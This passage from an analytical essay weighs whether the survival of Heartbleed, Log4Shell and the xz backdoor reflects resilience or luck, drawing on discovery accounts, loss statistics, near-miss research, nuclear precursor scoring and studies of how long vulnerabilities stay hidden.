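Neel Mehta, the Google engineer who found Heartbleed, was reading OpenSSL's connection code line by line, which he called laborious, according to Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). That article is a write-up of his first interview about the bug, *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*, which he gave to the Australian security podcast Risky Business after more than six months of public silence on the subject. His main reason for reading the code was that other people had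 just found serious bugs in similar software, one known as "goto fail" in February 2014 and one in GnuTLS, another encryption library, in March. He sensed that such discoveries were speeding up and wanted to know what state the code was in.

Codenomicon's engineers found the same flaw in a different way. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* reports that two of them were updating the company's protocol test suite, which checks how programs handle network messages. They were adding a feature called Safeguard, meant to recognise kinds of vulnerability that nobody had detected before.

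A second discovery within 12 days would be unlikely if people found and reported Heartbleed independently and at a steady rate. Mehta's discovery came 737 days after the flaw's release, so we can assume a rate of about one discovery every 737 days. The chance of at least one more in the next t days is then 1 − e^(−t/737), which is 1.6 percent for 12 days.

A rate estimated from one event is uncertain, but averaging over the rates that could plausibly have produced that event still gives a chance of 1.6 to 3.2 percent, depending on the starting assumption. The 12-day window was also chosen with hindsight. A second team could have found the flaw independently at any time in the 17 days before it became public on 7 April, and the chance of that is 2.3 percent.

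So either something fairly unlikely happened or the assumption of a steady, independent rate is wrong. The 2 percent is the chance of such a pair if only coincidence was at work, not the probability that the double discovery was a coincidence. That probability also depends on how well other explanations account for the double discovery.

Mehta's account supports the idea that scrutiny had risen. He thought research into encryption software had reached a "critical mass" that spring because encryption had become much more important within a year. The same formula shows how much more scrutiny it would have taken:

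| Rate of discovery in spring 2014, compared with the two-year average | Chance of a second discovery within 12 days |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.6% |
| 5 times as high | 8% |
| 10 times as high | 15% |
| 40 times as high | 48% |

A tenfold rise seems plausible for code that hardly anyone had been reading, and it makes the second discovery about nine times as likely as the steady rate does. But the explanation fits Mehta better than Codenomicon, whose engineers described a product update rather than a reaction to that spring's bugs.

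Perhaps the two discoveries were not independent. Durumeric and colleagues write that news of the bug spread privately among "inner tech circles" before the disclosure. Cloudflare knew on 31 March, two days before Codenomicon found the flaw. Even a vague rumour of trouble in OpenSSL could have led a testing firm to examine it. But the order of the dates is the only evidence for this. Codenomicon said on its website about the bug that its engineers and Mehta had found it independently, as a reader pointed out on LWN (2014). Durumeric and colleagues accept that the discoveries were independent, as does Wheeler in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*.

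Others may have found Heartbleed earlier and kept quiet, but that wouldn't explain why two teams found it within two weeks of each other. If most finders keep quiet, reports are rare at all times, and two close together are just as surprising. The double discovery would suggest earlier secret ones only if somebody had been searching as hard in 2012 and 2013 as Mehta and Codenomicon were in 2014. An intelligence agency might have been, since it has reason to study encryption even when the subject isn't in the news. Mehta thought it unlikely that spies had used the flaw before he found it, but said he didn't have all the facts.

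Coincidence is also possible. Researchers report so many flaws that some pairs of discoveries will fall close together by chance, and people remember those pairs.

Rising scrutiny is still the best explanation, perhaps with some help from rumour. If this is right, Codenomicon would probably have reported the flaw in early April even if Mehta had spent March on something else, and if it hadn't, somebody else would likely have done so within months. But this reasoning applies only to 2014. Scrutiny rose that year because people had found bugs in other programs, and if they had found those bugs in 2016 instead, Heartbleed might well have lasted until then.

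### Why nobody applied the 2016 warning to Log4j

When the Log4j team accepted the JNDI feature in 2013, the danger was not yet widely known. It became much better known over the following years, according to an appendix to the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. In 2015, Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence gave a conference talk on how a Java program that rebuilds objects from untrusted data can run an attacker's code. In August 2016, at Black Hat USA, one of the largest security conferences, Alvaro Munoz and Oleksandr Mirosh of Hewlett Packard Enterprise demonstrated how attackers could run arbitrary code through JNDI lookups, the same mechanism Log4Shell uses. Other researchers published more on JNDI attacks in 2017 and 2019.

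More than five years passed between the Black Hat talk and the Alibaba engineer's email. Log4j was widely used. Programmers downloaded it 28.6 million times from August to November 2021, and almost 7,000 open source projects depended on it.

The board's findings suggest several reasons why nobody made the connection. The talk was about JNDI, so anyone using its warning had to work out which programs passed strangers' text to JNDI. Log4j was not an obvious candidate because people expect a logging library to record text without acting on it. A programmer checking their own application would have seen a line that logged the username from a failed login, with no sign that it could contact a remote server.

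To find the flaw in 2016, someone would have had to check whether a new attack technique applied to a Log4j feature that was already three years old. Log4j's own developers were best placed to do this, but they were volunteers without dedicated security staff, and nobody was responsible for that kind of review. The board thought that they might not have introduced the flaw at all if they had had access to training in secure coding.

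The Apache developers told the board that automated security testing would not have caught Log4Shell. This is plausible, because such tools mostly look for crashes and mishandled memory, whereas Log4j was looking up references in log messages, as its developers had built it to do.

Researchers found more flaws in Log4j within three weeks of the disclosure. This suggests that few experts had studied the code carefully before then, although a famous flaw also attracts researchers looking for others.

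Apart from the Alibaba engineer, Log4Shell has no known independent discoverer, whereas Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently. BoundaryX, the company that posted about Log4Shell on WeChat, may have worked it out from Apache's candidate fix. If discoveries come at a steady rate, one reported discovery in about 3,050 days implies roughly an 11 percent chance of another within a year and a 50 percent chance within almost six years. That is probably too pessimistic, because knowledge of JNDI attacks was spreading and the rate must have been higher in 2021 than in 2014. Still, it would not have been surprising if the flaw had stayed hidden for another year or two.

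It also mattered that the finder reported the flaw to Apache. The board looked into press reports that China's government had sanctioned Alibaba for breaking Chinese law in its handling of the flaw. It found no official public explanation, and the government didn't answer the board's question about sanctions. Chinese officials did tell the board that Alibaba had notified the industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer's first email to Apache. The board worried that China's disclosure rules could give its government early access to serious flaws, and that punishing Alibaba would discourage other researchers from going to the developers first.

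Log4Shell therefore looks more like a lucky discovery than Heartbleed does. The general danger was public, but only one person is known to have independently connected it to Log4j, and that person chose to report the flaw to Log4j's developers.

### How Freund found the xz backdoor

Andres Freund wrote in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that he hadn't noticed anything while logging in, correcting the popular story that slow logins had annoyed him. He gave a much fuller account on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024), ten days after the disclosure.

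Freund works on the database PostgreSQL, mostly on its performance. He was checking whether a colleague's change would slow down one kind of workload, an effect of only 1 or 2 percent. His results varied too much from run to run, so he looked at what else the machine was doing. SSH server processes kept appearing and using a surprising amount of processor time. The machine was on the open internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in, but the server should have rejected these attempts almost immediately.

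He saw this more than once over several hours before deciding to look into it. When he recorded which code the processor was running, he found that the server was spending its time in liblzma, a compression library that a login shouldn't need, and his tool couldn't name the function. This seemed vaguely familiar, and he eventually remembered that about a month earlier, after some package updates, his automated tests of PostgreSQL had produced errors involving the same library. The errors came from valgrind, a program that reports improper uses of memory. He had started to investigate but dropped it when he had to travel.

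The widely quoted half-second delay comes from Freund's public disclosure, for which he timed failed logins. The cause was hard to trace because the implant was designed to avoid observation. The delay disappeared when he started the server by hand and returned only when systemd started it. He then found he could reproduce the problem without running a server. Printing the program's help text took about half a second when the settings met the implant's conditions, and about a hundredth of a second when they didn't.

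Freund also built the library himself from the public repository and found nothing wrong with it, so he suspected that someone had compromised Debian. Debian's package did contain the altered script, but Debian had copied it from xz's own release archive. The script read from test files that no test in version 5.6.0 used. Freund looked up who had added them and found that it was Tan, who was also the project's security contact. He therefore reported the backdoor to Debian and the other distributors rather than to the project, a few days after he first felt sure that something was wrong.

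Freund himself says that luck was involved, and in the podcast he is specific about it:

| Circumstance | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| He was measuring performance that month, whereas before other PostgreSQL releases he had mostly been finishing and reviewing code | He was watching processor use closely |
| His test server had slower processor cores than his laptop, and he had not enabled their speed boost | The delay looked larger |
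| He had turned off password logins | Otherwise he could have put the processor time down to password checking |
| He built his software with frame pointers, a debugging aid that changes how a program lays out its memory | The implant expected a different layout and set off valgrind |
| Debian had not yet packaged version 5.6.1, in which Tan had dealt with those errors | The warnings were still there for him to see |

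He isn't sure he would have solved it without the earlier valgrind errors, or if Debian had moved to 5.6.1 sooner.

The attackers' mistake was at least as important. To keep readable text out of the implant, they had encoded the names of the functions it needed to find. At start-up it compared these, character by character, with the names in every library the server had loaded, which took most of the half second. Freund thinks most of this work was unnecessary. A minimal version would have added perhaps tens of milliseconds at start-up, and the rest could have waited until someone connected. He suspects less experienced people were overusing techniques that more skilled colleagues had built for them. He says he probably wouldn't have noticed anything if they had been more restrained.

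Other parts of the discovery owed less to luck. Freund was running Debian's unstable branch, which exists partly so that developers can try new versions before everyone else gets them. Because the source was open, he could compare the repository, the archive and Debian's package, and see who had added the files. He also had good tools, including a processor feature that records the exact path a program takes, which helped because the implant interfered with ordinary debuggers.

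An existing security measure also helped expose the xz backdoor. When the SSH server starts on these systems, it looks up the addresses of the functions it needs, then makes the table of addresses read-only so that nothing can redirect them later. The implant therefore had to act in the brief period before the table was locked, which Freund says forced its makers into complicated workarounds. He used to be sceptical of protections that slow programs down a little and only make an attack more awkward. After xz he valued them more, because an attacker who has to work around them is more likely to do something noticeable.

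The memory errors are harder to classify. Fedora had recently begun building its packages with frame pointers, so people there saw valgrind errors too. In an online discussion started by the user bontchev, one participant regretted that "we didn't dig into the weird valgrind errors more". Another replied that this was hindsight. The errors were odd, but they came from an obscure part of the code where compiler optimisations seemed to be involved, and xz's maintainer was responsive and seemed to be handling the problem. Valgrind had therefore reported errors in at least two places, but people at Fedora accepted Tan's false explanation and Freund went travelling. This supports both readings of xz, because the warning reached several competent people and all of them initially let it go.

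### What if Freund had ignored it?

The backdoored library was already in the Fedora 40 beta, and Tan had spent several weeks recommending its "great new features" for Fedora 40 and 41, according to a message quoted in a reply to Freund on Mastodon. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, says the episode showed open source's strength, but it treated all its own machines that had run the affected Fedora versions as compromised and reinstalled them. If nobody had raised the alarm, the backdoor would probably have reached at least one ordinary release within weeks.

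Systemd's planned change would have made libsystemd load liblzma only when something needed compressing, which never happens during an SSH login. Freund agrees that this would have made the backdoor's redirection much harder, and Cox makes a stronger claim in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. But the change would have protected only systems that adopted the new systemd. If a distribution had frozen its software that spring with the backdoored xz and the old systemd, its users could have been exposed for as long as they kept that release.

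The change also wouldn't have revealed anything. The implant would have stayed in liblzma, unable to reach the SSH server, and Tan would still have been a trusted maintainer with time to look for another way in. One participant in the discussion that bontchev started had heard of several other indirect routes from xz to the SSH server, though this is hearsay.

The systemd change may have helped Freund find the backdoor. The developers were just trimming dependencies, but he thinks the change forced the attackers to release before they were ready. They added the test files less than a day before version 5.6.0 but didn't add the test that used them until 5.6.1, which he found suspicious early on. The route into the SSH server didn't have to exist. According to Cox's timeline, Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't modify the server in this way, and LWN reports that systemd's lead developer, Lennart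 Poettering, has since posted example code for reporting a program's status without loading the whole library.

Many people suggested after the attack that distributions should check that a release archive matches the repository. This would have flagged the altered build script, which wasn't in the repository. But legitimate archives often differ from their repositories too. A participant in the same discussion explained that distributions have long treated the developers' official archive as authoritative, and that developers may object if someone ships anything else. Reviewers would have had to pick out one suspicious file among many harmless differences, and Freund says the altered script would have looked plausible to anyone used to such files.

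Fedora already regenerated some of the build files itself instead of trusting the ones in the archive, and was still affected. A stricter check might have worked against this attack, but the attackers would presumably have known about it and adapted. Freund thinks they could have committed the script openly to the repository without anyone noticing. Comparing the archive with the repository would then have found no difference.

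Freund is unsure how long the backdoor would have lasted before someone else noticed the symptoms. He doesn't think the version he found could have stayed hidden for years, because administrators tend to watch how SSH behaves. But plenty of software wastes processor time without anyone caring, and constant login attempts would have been an easy explanation. If version 5.6.2 or 5.6.3 had cut the delay to a few milliseconds, he isn't sure anyone would have found the backdoor soon. He thinks the most realistic way to find it would then have been to trace a break-in back to xz, by which point the attackers would already have been using it.

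Finding the xz backdoor within 33 days was lucky. Finding it within a year or so might not have required luck if the attackers had left the code unchanged. But they had already released a repaired version within two weeks, and they probably would have kept revising it.

Freund is less confident than some optimists about xz that thousands of people have the skills to chase down an odd symptom. Finding the cause took all his skill, including a detailed knowledge of how Linux loads programs. He doubts he would have managed it if he had started his career later, because systems have become much more complicated to learn. Many people can notice that a program is slow, but far fewer can trace the cause through a library the program isn't supposed to use.

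### Do many eyes find the flaws?

Supporters of open source have long argued that publishing code makes it safer. An article on Heartbleed in The Register (2014) summarized the theory as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This works if many people read the code and each has an independent chance of seeing the mistake. If every reader has a 10 percent chance, 50 readers have a 99.5 percent chance of finding a flaw between them, but two readers have only a 19 percent chance.

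OpenSSL was much closer to having two readers. Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) that a German graduate student, working as an unpaid volunteer, made the mistake in 2011 and a British consultant approved it. Thousands of large companies then used the code for free without reviewing it. The student, Robin Seggelmann, told the press that very few of OpenSSL's many users actively took part in the project. The Register put the amount of code to audit at 429,699 lines.

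The security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2014) was more troubled by how plain the mistake was. The new code contained a length field, and programmers know that they have to check those. He wrote that noticing such a flaw shouldn't require "absolute heroism", one of the smartest people in the field and three years. (It was closer to two.)

The developer Marcus Povey defended the theory in *Heartbleed requiem* (2014), arguing that people knew about Heartbleed only because OpenSSL's code was open to outside review. That is true of Mehta's discovery, but not obviously of Codenomicon's, because a protocol test suite exchanges messages with a running program and so works on closed software too.

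Log4j had a different problem. The calculation above assumes that reviewers' chances of finding a flaw are independent, but reviewers who share a blind spot will all miss the same flaw. Someone who didn't know about JNDI attacks would have seen the lookup feature as a convenience, and 50 such reviewers would have done little better than two. This fits well with the board's conclusion that a single reviewer with the right experience could have found the flaw.

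No one found the xz backdoor by reading the code. A participant in the discussion that bontchev started concluded that if an attacker can reach the SSH server through a neglected compression library, every change to every library is a security matter. Nobody can be that suspicious of everything, and the participant thought open source would not have flourished if contributors had tried.

Bryan Cantrill, a host of Oxide and Friends, offered a subtler defence. He suggested that because the code was open, the attackers had to work hard to hide the implant, and that the concealment may have caused the delay that exposed it. Freund disagreed. The tricks that kept the build script out of the repository did not affect how fast the implant ran. The delay came from the encoded names in the compiled code, and an implant in a closed program could have had the same fault.

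Openness helped mostly after Freund had become suspicious, because it let an outsider work out within days what had happened and who was responsible. In all three cases, it did very little to get someone to look in the first place. Mehta read OpenSSL because of bugs in other libraries. In the same interview, he said he suspected similar mistakes in libjpeg, which handles images, and zlib, which, like xz, compresses data.

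## What can three survived incidents prove?

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz all passed without a catastrophe, though luck played a part in at least two of the discoveries. Three good outcomes in a row are some evidence that the world copes with such flaws, but weaker evidence than they seem.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose every serious flaw in a shared component has the same chance, q, of ending in catastrophe, and that no outcome affects another. The chance of surviving three in a row is then (1 − q)³, which is about 73 percent if q is 10 percent and still 12.5 percent if q is 50 percent.

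Statisticians commonly reject a value of q if it would make the observed result rarer than one in twenty. The highest value they can't reject is the 95 percent upper bound. Here, that is the value at which (1 − q)³, the chance of three clean incidents, equals 0.05. The cube root of 0.05 is about 0.37, so q is about 63 percent. By this standard, three clean incidents can't refute the view that most such flaws end in catastrophe.

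The bound is a worst case. The usual starting point for a best guess is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before any evidence every value of q from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. It then gives more weight to values that make the evidence more likely. The weighted average is (failures + 1) / (incidents + 2), which is 1/5 here, or 20 percent.

| Incidents without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on q | Best guess from a uniform prior |
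|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

If q were 5 percent, the chance of n clean incidents would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 percent for 58 incidents and 4.8 percent for 59. So 59 is the smallest number that brings the chance below one in twenty. At three famous incidents a decade, reaching 59 would take about two centuries.

The 20 percent depends heavily on the uniform prior, which starts from an average of 50 percent, and few people expect half of all serious flaws to end in catastrophe. Three incidents barely change a firm opinion. Someone who started at 1 percent, as confident as if they had updated a uniform prior on 98 clean incidents, would now be at 0.97 percent.

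Three survivals should still make an undecided person more optimistic. Suppose an optimist puts q, the chance of not surviving such an incident, at 1 percent, and a pessimist puts it at 30 percent. The optimist would have given three survivals a 97 percent chance, and the pessimist 34 percent. Someone who had thought both equally likely to be right should now put the chance that the optimist is right at about 74 percent.

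### Why these are not clean trials

The three incidents were different kinds of event, but the reasoning so far treats them as repeated trials of the same thing. Once Log4Shell was public, anyone could use it, and many attackers did, so its outcome is some evidence of how well organisations hold up under attack. The xz case offers evidence about detection, because the backdoor was removed from circulation before it reached most of its targets. Nobody has seen what its makers would have done with access to a large share of the world's Linux servers.

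How people choose the cases matters even more. Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz are famous as near misses, and a list of near misses contains no catastrophes by definition. If four of ten known serious flaws had ended in catastrophe, anyone who picked three famous escapes from the other six would count no failures and get the same 20 percent, even though the true rate was 40 percent.

Selection also works in the opposite direction, making the average flaw look worse than it is. These three flaws became famous because they were so dangerous, while maintainers fix many lesser ones without press coverage. Any list of known cases also omits implants that nobody has found.

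A fairer sample would include every dangerous failure of a shared component, however it ended. NotPetya would have to be in it.

### The case that went wrong

In June 2017 attackers tampered with an update to accounting software used by many companies in Ukraine. The update installed NotPetya, a program that spread from machine to machine and made them unusable. NotPetya came from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and soon hit major companies far from its target, as Johansmeyer recounts in *Surprising stats: the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*. It reached at least 65 countries.

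The usual damage figure, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, put the damage between $3 billion and $57 billion. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, rejects both ends of that range as outliers and settles on the White House figure, or $13 billion in 2025 money. The estimates he keeps run only from $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion is a figure he once gave off the cuff at an insurance workshop.

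NotPetya harmed many organisations at once, but it is debatable whether it was a catastrophe in the sense used here, because a dollar total doesn't show how long they took to recover. If it counts, the record becomes one failure in four. The rule of succession then gives a 33 percent chance that the next incident is a failure, instead of 20, and the upper bound rises from 63 to 75 percent. One borderline case can change the estimates this much because the sample is so small.

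NotPetya also resembles xz more closely than Heartbleed or Log4Shell does. In both operations, attackers hid malicious code in trusted software and relied on routine updates to deliver it. Nobody caught the compromised update to the Ukrainian accounting program in time. That program was far less widely used than xz, so attackers can evidently do billions of dollars of damage without compromising a component that everyone uses.

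### What the loss figures add

Tom Johansmeyer, who researches cyber insurance at the University of Kent, has compiled the best numerical support for the optimists. He lists 24 events from 1998 to 2024 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, 82 percent of it between 1998 and 2004, when worms such as SoBig and MyDoom spread. No event since 2009 has reached the overall average of $14.8 billion. Even in 2003, the worst year, these events cost less than half as much as natural disasters did in 2024.

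Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb such losses and that governments should put more effort into recovery. He has also argued that cyber damage is easier to reverse than storm damage. After Hurricane Ida, for example, crews had to travel to tens of thousands of separate places to make repairs.

He calls all 24 events catastrophes, a looser use of the word than the one here. His list includes SQL Slammer at $2 billion, although Healey's bank was back online after a week.

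The data is poor, as he admits. Many of the 93 estimates he collected come from popular articles that seem to copy one another. For one virus, the only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion", so he picked $1 billion and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". The worms SoBig, MyDoom and Klez make up 52 percent of the total. He chose their figures largely because they matched those of Mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. His subtotals by category add up to $378 billion, not $356 billion.

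If the early figures are too high, the true total is even smaller, which would support Johansmeyer's claim that the losses are manageable. But it would weaken his claim that things have improved since 2004, because lower early figures would make the decline less steep. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he concedes that such events may be getting more frequent, after four in 16 months, though those four together cost only $5.7 billion.

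Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz are not on the list. Each either cost less than $800 million or has no published estimate. For Log4Shell, a missing estimate seems more likely. The 33,000 staff hours that one US cabinet department spent on it would cost about $3.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour, and about 240 organisations with similar bills would bring the total to $800 million. Stolen secrets, which may be the main harm from Heartbleed, mostly have no published price.

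Other insurance specialists are more worried. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites an estimate of about $8 billion for the 2017 ransomware outbreak WannaCry, twice Johansmeyer's figure before adjusting for inflation. Eling urges insurers and governments to act before a larger event sets off a chain reaction. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer puts little trust in such scenarios because they extrapolate so far from so little data.

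Johansmeyer is right that a scenario isn't a forecast, but his own record can't rule out an event like the one described. No such event has happened in 27 years, so the same one-in-twenty standard gives an upper bound of about 11 percent a year. If the true rate were only once a century, the average cost would be $35 billion a year, against about $13 billion a year for everything on his list. The worst case could therefore account for most of the expected loss even though it has never happened. The disagreement is about whether anything makes it impossible. Reversibility is the best candidate, and it deserves more study than the loss totals do.

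### How people read near misses

A record of narrow escapes tends to make people feel safer than these numbers justify. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who had failed.

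In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely. The undecided person above, by contrast, revises an estimate of q after seeing three survivals.

The effect depends on how people interpret the escape. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more.

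Black and Schneier disagree about xz in much the same way. They accept nearly all the same facts, but Black describes a compromise that an outsider caught in time, while Schneier describes one that almost succeeded. The experiments can't show which is right, but they suggest that Black's description, even if fair, is more likely to leave maintainers without money and help, which Black doesn't want.

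Experience may not correct this. According to Georgetown University, Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learned from near misses only if the incident belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. The valgrind errors that xz produced belonged to no such category, which may be why the people who saw them did not pursue them.

Sceptics can misread near misses too. The risk-communication consultant Sandman points out that it is surprisingly hard to tell a warning from a false alarm, even afterwards. He thinks safety professionals are prone to a version of the gambler's fallacy, believing that a run of near misses means an accident is overdue. Surviving Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor doesn't guarantee that we will survive the next incident, but it doesn't make survival less likely either.

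*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two main ways for organisations to learn more when they have too few events to count. They can study each event in much greater detail, or they can simulate events that didn't happen. The paper warns that neither is sure to produce valid knowledge. Nuclear regulators have done both at once for more than four decades.

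### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate the danger by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore looks for "precursors", events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core "if additional failures had occurred".

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts start with a risk model of the particular plant. They mark everything that actually failed as failed, leave everything else at its normal reliability, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. They also check whether other equipment was unavailable at the same time, because two overlapping faults can be much more dangerous than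 the same faults at different times.

An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of cooling water to the steam generators. An operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The crew restored the emergency supply by hand and the core survived. The NRC scored the event at one in a hundred. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts only three of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 that scored above one in ten.

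The scores make a run of good outcomes more informative than a record of no accidents. They also show how much near misses differ in risk, which a simple count would hide. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in ten years, and two of them, both involving a loss of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

Nobody has a comparable model of the world's software, or reliable failure rates to put in one. But the first step is to list the safeguards that remained, which can be done without either.

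### The safeguards left on 29 March 2024

By the day Freund went public, the project's own review, fuzzing and the distributions' checks had all failed to stop the backdoor. Suppose Freund had then said nothing. These safeguards remained:

| Safeguard | What it could still have done | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else investigates slow logins | Expose the backdoor before wide use | Tan could have removed most of the delay in the next version |
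| Someone pursues the valgrind errors | The same | Version 5.6.1 had dealt with them, and people had believed Tan's explanation |
| The systemd change | Cut the backdoor off from the SSH server | Only on systems that adopted it; it would have exposed nothing |
| Gradual release, with test versions first | Give people more time to look | Useless unless someone looked |
| Firewalls | Keep the key holder away from many servers | Some SSH servers have to be open to the internet |
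| Investigation of a break-in | Trace it back to xz and stop further use | Works only after the harm has begun |
| Reinstalling affected machines | Limit how long the harm lasts | Slow if a large share of servers needs it at once |

Several of the six or seven safeguards against the xz backdoor would have failed together. The slow logins and the memory errors were both symptoms of clumsy code, so a cleaner version would have removed both. A gradual release helps only if there is a symptom for someone to find. These three therefore amount to one safeguard, the chance that somebody would investigate a symptom in time, as Freund did. The systemd change was independent of that chance, but it was only a partial safeguard.

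This suggests a usable test, which is to count the safeguards that still stood in the way of a particular harm on a chosen date, including the one that worked. Safeguards that would have failed for the same reason count as one. The good outcome was resilience if several independent safeguards remained, and luck if only one did, however skilful the person who supplied it.

A safeguard should count as resilience only if there is evidence that it works, because after a narrow escape it is easy to assume that someone would have noticed the problem. The attackers' restraint shouldn't count, since defenders don't control it.

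Whether surviving the xz backdoor shows resilience or luck depends on which harm is being considered. Only one real safeguard and part of a second stood between the backdoor and secret access to a large number of servers, so avoiding that access was mostly luck. A catastrophe would also have required the key holder to use that access destructively, on machines that firewalls didn't protect, and to do damage that organisations couldn't repair within months.

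A rough score in the NRC's style makes the difference clearer, though every number in it is a guess. If there was a 50 percent chance that nobody else would have found the backdoor before it reached stable versions of Linux, and a 50 percent chance that enough of those versions would have kept the old systemd, the chance of widespread secret access was 25 percent. If there was then a 10 percent chance that the key holder would have chosen destruction over spying, and a 30 percent chance that recovery would have taken more than a few months, the chance of catastrophe was 0.75 percent, or about one in 130.

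The 10 percent is a guess, though the true figure can't be zero, because NotPetya was destructive even though it came from an intelligence agency. Someone with different guesses could easily get a result ten times higher or lower. But even one in 130 is well above the level at which the NRC would call a near miss significant and report it to Congress.

Heartbleed had two independent finders, if Codenomicon really did find it independently of Mehta, while Log4Shell had only one known finder before the fix. But after Log4Shell was disclosed, thousands of organisations patched, filtered traffic and watched for intruders, and a mistake by one of them didn't disable the others. There was therefore much more than one safeguard against a general collapse of services.

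## How long do serious flaws stay hidden, and does AI-assisted search shorten that time?

Heartbleed went unreported for two years, which is short for a flaw in OpenSSL. Log4Shell went unreported for more than eight, which is long but far from unheard of. Sceptics still cite both as failures of vigilance.

### How old flaws are when someone fixes them

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,914 flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, from 11 popular open source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. The researchers counted from the first change that introduced a flaw to the last change that fixed it, a period that starts a little before the hidden time used here and ends a little after.

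Nobody had recorded when most of these flaws began, so the researchers estimated the dates. For each flaw, they looked up when programmers had last changed the lines of code that the fix touched, and took a weighted average of those dates. The estimate for a single flaw is often wrong by two years or more, but the errors go in both directions and largely cancel out in an average. For an average over 100 flaws, the margin of error is about 176 days. The researchers checked the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins other people had already traced by hand.

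| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser) | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| Apache web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| All flaws in the study | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so programmers are no more likely to fix a five-year-old flaw in the coming year than a month-old one. The share of flaws that outlast t days is e^(−t/1,501). By the study's measure, Heartbleed lasted about 830 days, and roughly 58 percent of flaws last longer. Log4Shell lasted about 3,060 days, and roughly 13 percent last longer, though this comparison is looser because Log4j is written in Java and the study covered only C and C++ code. In OpenSSL, where Heartbleed occurred, half the flaws lasted more than 2,509 days, about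 three times as long as Heartbleed.

This weakens the argument for resilience more than the two famous cases do, because Heartbleed's lifetime was ordinary and so can't be put down to bad luck. True lifetimes are probably even longer, because the study could include only flaws that somebody had found.

The flaws that programmers fix have also been getting older, by about 43 days a year on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is probably because programmers introduce flaws at least as fast as they fix them, while the code as a whole ages. If programmers were instead making fewer new mistakes and working through the old ones, the distribution of flaw ages should have changed shape as old flaws came to dominate, and it didn't. But Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that both programs became more secure over the years, although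 today's developers don't necessarily write safer code.

Fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI-assisted search, and Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a success for defenders. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory errors, a kind of flaw they are good at finding.

That doesn't prove fuzzing failed, because a new tool that finds ten-year-old flaws raises the average age of the flaws people fix that year, even while it makes the software safer. AI will have the same effect, so the age of newly found flaws is a poor measure of whether search is getting faster. It would be better to measure how long flaws last if they were introduced after the tool arrived, but it is too early to do this for the newest AI models.

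### How often two people find the same flaw

If an intelligence agency finds a flaw and keeps it secret, everyone else depends on a second person to find and report it. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often a flaw is found a second time.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They found that 12.7 percent had been rediscovered, meaning that two different parties had reported the same flaw. They corrected an earlier version of the study because some apparent duplicates in Chrome came from one person reporting twice, or from Google's automated tests finding the same flaw again.

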